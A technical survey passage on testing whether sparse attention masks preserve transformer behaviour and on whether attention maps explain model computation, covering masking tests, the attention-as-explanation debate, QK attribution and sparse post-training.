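In *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?*, Wang, Razanajato and colleagues (2026) recompute the set of kept keys at every layer. They calculate full attention from the current state, which earlier masks have already altered, use it to choose the keys, and then pass on only the masked output.

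Freezing the kept set tests whether the cells on the map are enough. Recomputing the set tests the selection rule instead, so if only the recomputed version works, the rule is sound but the original map doesn't show a sufficient set. Freezing also requires holding the text fixed, because the recorded rows no longer match the text once the model generates a different token.

### What to measure

The error in a head's output is the most direct measure, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the part that changed.

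The next-token distribution reflects later layers. To compare distributions fairly, the masked and unmasked runs should process the same text, even where the masked model would have chosen a different token (teacher forcing). Two common summaries are the share of positions where both runs rank the same token first and the change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the actual text lower probability.

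*Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (Ruiz Williams, 2026) gives a condition for the top token to stay the same. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If the top two logits differ by γ and the mask moves each logit by less than γ/2, the top token can't change. Shifts of 0.9 are therefore safe when the gap is 2.0, but shifts of 0.06 can change the top token when the gap is 0.1. A mask can seem harmless on text where the model is confident and still change the top token where the top two logits are close.

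Letting the masked model generate freely is an even stricter test, because one changed token affects everything that follows. But a differently worded answer isn't necessarily worse, so this test also needs a task score.

### Tests that keep the heaviest keys

Deshmukh and colleagues tested how many keys Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needs on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. They calculated the true attention weights and let each head use only the keys with the largest weights, except in the first layer, which kept full attention. On this task, the model matched full attention with 2.5% of the tokens according to the paper's text, or 5% according to the figure caption. The test doesn't establish that 95% of the weight is the right threshold, because it used a fixed share of keys, or that the kept keys were necessary, because the researchers reported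 no tail run.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 tasks modelled on RULER, at up to 128K tokens. They averaged the weights over all heads in a layer and kept the keys with the highest average weights. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's scores at 128K tokens, where full attention scored 96.46.

| Keys per query | Each query has its own keys | 64 neighbouring queries share keys |
|---|---|---|
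| 2,048 | 96.67 | 96.62 |
| 256 | within 0.56 of full attention | 79.44 |

When each query kept its own 256 keys, about 0.4% of an average row, the score hardly changed. When 64 queries shared 256 keys, the score fell by 17 points, and the scores of three other models fell by about as much. The two masks contain almost the same number of cells, so the difference comes from where the cells are. So when a filtered map is described as a set of stripes, its exact kept cells may be sufficient even though a mask of vertical segments with the same total size is not.

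With 2,048 keys per query, the four larger models scored within 0.7 points of full attention at 128K tokens. But these scores are averages over 13 tasks, and a drop of 0.67 points could come from one task losing 8.7 points while the others stay the same. The researchers also don't report how much attention weight the keys held, so readers can't convert the results into a coverage threshold.

*CSAttention* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that accuracy depends on finding the heaviest keys. On four LongBench tasks, Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when a speed-up method found a larger share of the true heaviest keys. The paper's own method kept about 5% of tokens and scored 52.04 on LongBench, compared with 52.41 for full attention. But it masks only generated tokens, so most of the map stayed intact.

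### STREAM and its two-token criterion

Rosser and colleagues turned the masking test into a search for the smallest sufficient mask. Their algorithm, STREAM, divides the map into blocks, typically 32 tokens on each side. For each block of queries, it estimates which k blocks of keys have the highest scores and removes the rest. It then searches for the smallest k at which the model still produces the same two consecutive output tokens.

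The search removed 97–99% of the links between tokens in reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a small DeepSeek model. It removed 90–96% in tests where Gemma 3 1B had to find a planted sentence, and the path from that sentence to the answer remained visible.

Matching two tokens is a weak test of whether a model still behaves the same. Suppose a mask changes the top token at 10% of positions, independently of each other. The chance of two matching tokens in a row is 81%, but the chance of 100 is about 0.003%. The search makes this worse because it looks for the smallest mask that passes, which favours masks that pass by luck. In a reasoning trace, the next two tokens may also be easy to predict from the last few words. Two tokens copied from a planted sentence are harder to produce by chance, so the criterion is more convincing in the retrieval tests.

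Rosser and colleagues defend the criterion with an experiment that varied k. Once two tokens matched, larger values of k typically recovered the whole output. If this holds generally, the search stops close to the point where normal behaviour returns. But this result concerns masks larger than the chosen one, so the chosen mask should also be tested on the full output.

When the researchers set the amount of pruning in advance instead of searching for it, retrieval failed in some texts above 8,000 tokens, especially when the planted sentence was near the end. They blame the fixed k, which removes a larger share of the longer rows near the end. A coverage filter doesn't have this particular problem.

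They also looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few blocks of earlier text. They found different heads at different lengths, so a head that looks important at 3,000 tokens may not stand out at 10,000. The paper makes no causal claims.

One of its experiments comes closer to testing necessity. In a text of 1,000 tokens, retrieval failed with three blocks of keys per query block and succeeded with six. Subtracting the smaller mask from the larger one left the links whose addition made retrieval succeed. These seemed to carry the planted sentence to the answer along two routes, though some of them may be irrelevant. Showing that a route is necessary would require removing it from the larger mask and checking that retrieval fails.

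### Good medians and severe failures

Ruiz Williams tested much longer outputs on the small model Qwen2-0.5B. The model read each prompt with full attention and then generated 128 tokens with a mask. The mask kept the first token, a local window and a few distant blocks of 16 tokens. The program chose these blocks by comparing the query with each block's average key. The test covered three prompt lengths and four mask sizes, with five prompts for each combination, for 60 runs in total.

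None of the 60 runs produced the same 128 tokens as full attention, and every one diverged within 43 tokens. (An earlier version of the paper had called sparse attention bit-exact, which the new version corrects.) Under teacher forcing, the typical damage was much smaller:

| Keys kept | Median change in perplexity, 2K | Worst prompt, 2K | Median change in perplexity, 16K | Worst prompt, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
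| 97 | +12.5% | +69% | +40.8% | +9,877% |
| 193 | +2.6% | +27% | +25.7% | +2,688% |
| 385 | +0.2% | +12% | +9.5% | +498% |
| 769 | −0.3% | +4% | +4.6% | +152% |

An increase of 9,877% means that perplexity was about 100 times as high. The severe failures came from two of the five prompts at 16K tokens. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such failures runs from 5% to 85%. A median over the five prompts does not show either failure, so a masking test should report the worst cases and use many more prompts.

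The mask relied on estimates and may have missed some of the heaviest keys, so these failures don't show that the heaviest keys are insufficient. But in a separate measurement on one prompt of about 2,000 tokens, the estimates captured nearly as much weight as the best possible blocks. With 97 keys, the mask held 92.3% of the weight in layer 12, compared with 92.5% for the best choice. In retrieval tests with 97 keys, the masked model still got the first token right in only 8 of 45 cases, compared with 27 with full attention.

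Much of that 92.3% is weak evidence about retrieval, because the first token and the local window already held 79.6% and the distant blocks added less than 13 points. The mask could have missed the passage that answers the question, as in sink-only collapse, which would explain how both results could occur. The results come from different prompts, so we don't know how much weight the mask held in the cases that failed.

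### Why the result depends on the task

Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, compared six speed-up methods on nine tasks, using models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. Tolerance for masking varied widely:

| Task | Share of cells removed when scores drop |
|---|---|
| Answer one question about a given document | little loss even at 95% |
| Find several separate facts | 80–90% |
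| Combine scattered facts, or use most of the text | 50–67% for some methods |

An average over these tasks, or a test with only single questions, would hide the failures in the last row. The SampleAttention scores used earlier to compare thresholds are totals and averages of this kind.

The loss also depends on context length. When the methods kept one cell in twenty, the average relative loss in score fell from about 33% at 16K tokens to 20% at 64K. But keeping the loss near 20% took about one key in ten at 16K and one in twenty at 64K, so the number of keys needed still doubled.

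These methods estimate which cells are important, so bad estimates could explain some of the losses. *MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) removed this source of error by selecting the exact heaviest keys. Accuracy held up when the model had to find a planted sentence but fell sharply when it had to identify the most common words in a text. Counting words depends on tokens throughout the text, and in some layers the heaviest 20% of keys held only about 70% of the weight.

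Yang and Li offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, a row contains one planted key with a useful value vector and many background keys with random ones. The planted key scores high enough to rank among the top k, but there are so many background keys that full softmax gives it very little weight. Keeping only the top k keys and rescaling their weights increases the planted key's weight.

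Whether this helps depends on the output the task requires. Let t be the planted key's ideal share of the output, with the background average supplying the rest. (Yang and Li call this share α, but it isn't a coverage threshold.) If a method gives the planted key weight w, its error is about |t − w| times the distance between the planted value vector and the background average.

Suppose the planted key has 1% of the full weight, and the other keys in the top k together have another 1%. After rescaling, the planted key has 50%.

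| Task | Ideal share t | Error with full attention | Error with top k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the planted key | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Average the background | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Dropping the tail helps retrieval because it removes noise, but harms aggregation because it removes the answer. The two methods have equal errors when t is halfway between the two weights, which is 0.255 in this example. Yang and Li prove that, as rows become long, the method with the smaller error changes at this halfway point, provided that a few background keys don't dominate the top k. In their simulation, the change occurred at 0.50.

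The theorem did not predict results on real tasks. Yang and Li estimated t for retrieval and aggregation tasks and checked whether it predicted which method would be more accurate. The estimates varied, but the difference in accuracy never changed sign, although the theorem predicted it would. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable on the ordinary model Yang and Li tested. The theorem shows how dropping the tail could improve retrieval in a single row, but real tasks may depend on several keys, heads and layers at once.

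The benefit would also be small for a coverage filter. At α = 0.95, rescaling multiplies a kept weight by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so it can't raise a planted key from 1% to 50%. In the example above, the filter would have to keep most of the background to reach 95%. If a model scores higher with a coverage mask than with full attention, the gain is more likely due to chance than to noise removal within a row.

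For aggregation tasks, Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest another control. They drew keys at random in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, instead of taking the heaviest keys, and then averaged the value vectors. This gives the correct output on average because tail keys appear in proportion to their weights. Heavy keys are drawn repeatedly, so the number of distinct keys stays small. If a sink holds 95% of the weight, 600 draws include at most 31 distinct keys on average.

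Sampling about 32 distinct keys this way from a text of 16,000 tokens preserved accuracy on both retrieval and word counting. If a random sample works where an equal number of the heaviest keys fails, the output depends on a representative average over many tokens rather than on a few particular ones, so no small set of marked cells on the map would account for it.

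## From a filtered map to a claim about what the model computes

For a column stripe at a date to mean that the model uses the date to produce its answer, the head has to move information from that position into its output, that information has to come from the date, and the rest of the model has to depend on it. A heatmap shows none of this directly, and researchers have argued since 2019 about how much of it we can infer from attention weights.

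### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with models much simpler than a transformer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly used a recurrent network that read a text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged those vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive.

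They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient, which shows how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the averages rose to about 0.65 on both.

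They also expected different weights to give different predictions. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but a search found weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged. For classification tasks, the search maximised the difference from the original weights while allowing the output to change by at most 0.01, and it often found almost completely different weights. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably decide the answer.

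Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of moving them. They set the weights to zero from largest to smallest, rescaling the rest each time, until the classifier changed its decision. Then they repeated the test in the order given by the gradients. In every model that processed words in context, the gradient order was the faster one in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order was. Removing all the heavy weights left many decisions unchanged. These cases are tail runs that work, in the previous section's terms, so the heavy keys were not necessary for those decisions.

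Their results on single weights were more favorable to attention. Removing the heaviest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near-ties. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of alternative weights doesn't show that the original ones are unfaithful. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, whereas a plausible one only has to make sense to a reader. If several words in a review would each justify a negative verdict, attention to one of them can be a valid explanation without being the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, ignoring the part of the network that computes attention, so no one had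 shown that a trained model could produce such weights.

So they trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. On four datasets, these adversarial models were about as accurate as the originals. Their attention weights differed from the originals' by more than 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. This difference was large, but smaller than those found by the separate searches.

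They then tested whether the adversaries' weights were as informative as the originals, using a simple network that processed each word in isolation and combined the words with weights fixed in advance. The table gives the network's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
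| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four. The exception was the anemia data, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original weights. This suggests that trained attention picks out words that matter for the task, even though another model can reach the same predictions without it.

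In another control, they forced the original type of model to weight all words equally, and its score fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. Alternative weights prove little on such data, because the model hardly needs attention. The same check is easy to run on a transformer head. If equal weights leave the model's output unchanged, the head's map can't explain that output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversaries should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. How easily such adversaries arise depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the same training method to question answering and inference between sentences, where it failed to produce different weights.

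### From one attention layer to a transformer

In a transformer, a long attention row always has alternative weights that give the same output. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and by Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors with d entries is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those vectors. If the value vectors have 128 entries, the output from all 61,000 keys can be reproduced with at most 129 of them. For a flat row, the alternative map would put all its weight on those few keys, while the original spreads it across the whole row.

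But every row has such an alternative, whether or not its map is faithful, so finding one is not evidence against the map. The head also can't produce these weights, because softmax never gives a visible key a weight of exactly zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection therefore applies here too. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) also rejects the formal arguments against attention weights in transformers. It proposes "efficient attention", which isolates the part of the attention matrix that affects the output.

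The 2019 percentages don't apply to transformers, which have hundreds of heads in many layers and choose among thousands of possible tokens. Serrano and Smith themselves warned that models with several heads might behave differently. More recent experiments have tested large models directly.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked whether attention predicts what happens when a model loses part of its prompt. They masked tokens in every layer and head and measured the change in the probability of the response. For some models, such as Phi-3.5-mini, attention averaged over all heads predicted these changes poorly. The researchers then learned one coefficient for each head:

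score of a passage = sum over heads of (coefficient × attention from the response to the passage)

Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples, each randomly masked 32 times. On new prompts, the resulting score was about as accurate as methods that mask every prompt dozens of times. A question about the length of a field goal shows why. One head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances in the text, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Attention weights therefore contain usable information about what influences a response, but finding out which heads to trust required masking.

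Other experiments changed the attention weights directly. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) studied Molmo-7B, a vision-language model that points at objects by writing their coordinates. Replacing the attention map for one point with the map for another made the model more likely to write the other point's coordinates. A group of heads in layer 19 had the most influence on this change. For these heads, "the head attends to X, so the model uses X" is close to correct.

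*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested models that go through extra internal steps before answering a question about an image. The researchers took questions that the models could answer only with those steps, removed the steps, and changed only how the answer's attention was spread over the image. Even an ideal spread recovered only 49–60% of the correct answers.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found no consistent benefit from increasing attention to function tokens, such as "the", "of" or a comma. They added up to 2.0 to the attention score of every function token in four small language models. At the highest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and the effects on the other two were harmful or mixed.

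This is weak evidence that attention to function tokens doesn't matter. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens but tested behaviour at 40 to 90 tokens, and they used only two random seeds for each Llama model. The rise, about 20%, is also surprisingly small. Adding 2.0 to a score multiplies the key's weight by 7.4 relative to unchanged keys, so a rise that small would make sense in a single row only if function tokens already held around 80% of the weight.

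A low attention weight doesn't prove that a position is unimportant, either. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a model for a number-theory task in which each input position corresponds to a whole number. The researchers replaced the model's internal values at one position at a time and measured the effect on the output. Position 31 had the largest effect, although it received almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but wasn't among the ten with the largest effects.

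### What a key position holds in later layers

In the first layer, each key and value vector comes from a single token. From the second layer on, a position also holds information that earlier heads moved there, so a head attending to that position may be reading information from other tokens. This mixing may explain much of the 2019 results. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed more closely with gradients when the network processed words separately, and Serrano and Smith found that classifiers without this mixing changed their decisions after far fewer removals.

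*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Earlier heads mark the position of "Sally" as the name of an aunt before the relevant heads attend to it. These later heads therefore use information from the first "Aunt" even if they give its position no weight.

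Multiplying the attention maps of successive layers roughly traces information back to earlier tokens. Suppose each position keeps half of its content and takes the other half from attention. If position 2 gives 0.8 of its attention to token 1, then 40% of its new content comes from token 1. A head in the next layer that gives position 2 a weight of 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of its input from token 1 by this route. The calculation leaves out the value vectors and everything outside attention, so it only suggests where to look.

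Kamath and colleagues trace features instead of positions. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a first name. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network, approximates each internal vector as a sum of a few features. The researchers then estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones, which gives a graph of links from the prompt to the answer.

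Tracing information across layers is difficult because it can take so many routes. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or skip the layer, so there are 33 options per layer and almost 36,000 routes through three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer and its contribution can be split into one amount per head. However, links through the non-attention parts of the model then become approximations that may hold only for the prompt being studied.

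Masking a token in all layers, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, is simpler and requires no features. It measures the token's total influence through attention, but it also cuts off any information from other tokens that was stored at that position.

### Other heads can do the same job

A head can move information that the model could also get elsewhere. Researchers test for this by intervening on heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the main methods. The simplest sets a head's output to zero, but later layers may then receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces that risk. Another method identifies during training which heads the model can do without. In early experiments on BERT, most of the 144 heads could be removed individually with little effect.

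If removing a head has little effect, the head may do nothing useful, or another head may do the same thing. If heads A and B both copy the date, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both makes the model fail. Testing every pair would find cases where two heads do the same thing, but ChatGLM2-6B's 896 heads form 400,960 pairs, and three heads might share the job. In practice, researchers remove groups of heads they already suspect of doing the same thing, for example because their maps have the same stripe.

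Heads can also change their behaviour after an intervention. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads to change a prediction, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention weights of all other heads. They suspect that later heads normally start attending to the information when earlier ones stop, a behaviour known as the hydra effect.

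*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a similar control. The first run records every attention weight, and the second run removes the chosen head but reuses the recorded weights everywhere else. Later heads receive altered value vectors but can't redirect their attention. Comparing the result with ordinary removal shows how much the redirected attention matters. In that paper, the two methods gave similar results, so the size of the hydra effect seems to depend on the model, the heads and the task.

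These experiments mean that "this head attends to the date" and "the model needs this head to use the date" require separate evidence, because a head can do exactly what its map suggests without the model needing it.

### Why a head attends to a key, and what it moves

A map shows that a key's score was high, but not what made it high. Kamath and colleagues split the score into parts. Before the softmax, the score depends on the query position and the key position only through a product, so if each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

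score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

Here fᵢ is a feature at the query position with strength aᵢ, gⱼ is a feature at the key position with strength bⱼ, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The full sum also includes terms for biases and for what the features don't explain. With rotary position encoding, W changes with the distance between the two positions. The researchers call this method QK attribution.

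In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads' attention scores came partly from features for names in general and partly from features for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" only when calculating the scores, which left the value vectors unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In a multiple-choice question, heads attended to the correct option because of features that mark an answer as correct. Moving those features to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

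As Kamath and colleagues point out, the method explains scores but not weights, which also depend on every other key in the row. There is a simple partial remedy, because the ratio of two weights in the same row depends only on their scores:

ln(weight of key a / weight of key b) = score of a − score of b

Comparing a kept key with a dropped one therefore requires only the difference between their attributions. In the four-key example at the start, keys 4 and 2 had scores of 3.3 and 1.0. Suppose these split up as follows:

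| Part of the score | Key 4 | Key 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query looks for an aunt, key is an aunt's name | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Head favours any name | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Unexplained | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Key 4 has about ten times the weight of key 2, since e^2.3 is about 10, and most of that advantage comes from the aunt features. The general preference for names raises both scores but doesn't affect the comparison. The unexplained row matters too, because an attribution doesn't explain the difference if most of it falls in that row. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents another way to split these scores that also measures the unexplained part. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions in the model's internal vectors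 that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

What the head moves is a separate matter. For a link from feature s at the key position to feature t at the query position in the next layer, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's contribution as

contribution = attention weight × aₛ aₜ × (fₜᵀ U fₛ)

where U combines the head's value matrix and output projection. The heatmap supplies only the first factor. If the last factor is close to zero, the head attends to the key without passing that feature on, however dark the cell.

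The published examples are short prompts that the researchers chose to study. They show that an attention pattern can be fully explained in some cases, but not that a stripe in a 61,000-token text has a similar explanation.

### Training a model to have a sparse map

One can also train the model to use fewer cells instead of filtering a dense map. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, from December 2025, adds a gate to every query-key pair of a trained model. Each gate is open or closed, and the probability that it opens depends on the query and the key. A closed gate sets the pair's attention weight to exactly zero, without rescaling the others. Further training then minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit.

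In GPT-2, 0.22% of the cells stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The GPT-2 texts were 64 tokens long, so 0.22% is about five cells per head, and most rows are empty. The blank cells contribute nothing to the output, unlike the low-weight cells hidden in a filtered map.

The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of components that account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 copied a sequence of letters, the circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. Features were also easier to trace. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

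Attention sinks mostly disappeared in the sparse version of GPT-2. Attention to the first token stays high through the later layers of the original model, but in the sparse version it occurs mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth onward. This fits the earlier account of sinks as no-ops.

There is some evidence that the method works on longer texts. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with about 0.4% of its cells open found planted sentences in contexts of up to 8,192 tokens as reliably as a dense version with the same extra training (0.919 versus 0.918). The researchers call this test preliminary, and they didn't look for circuits in that model.

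Findings from a sparse model transfer only partly to the original. For two tasks, the researchers compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 and found an overlap of about 40–50%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of k heads out of 144 share k/144 of their members on average, which would be 42% for sets as large as the 61-head copying circuit. Individual cells overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

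The researchers don't regard this as a failure, because they aimed to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. But it means the sparse map describes a different model with similar predictions. A circuit found in that map is a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it requires intervening on the original model's heads.
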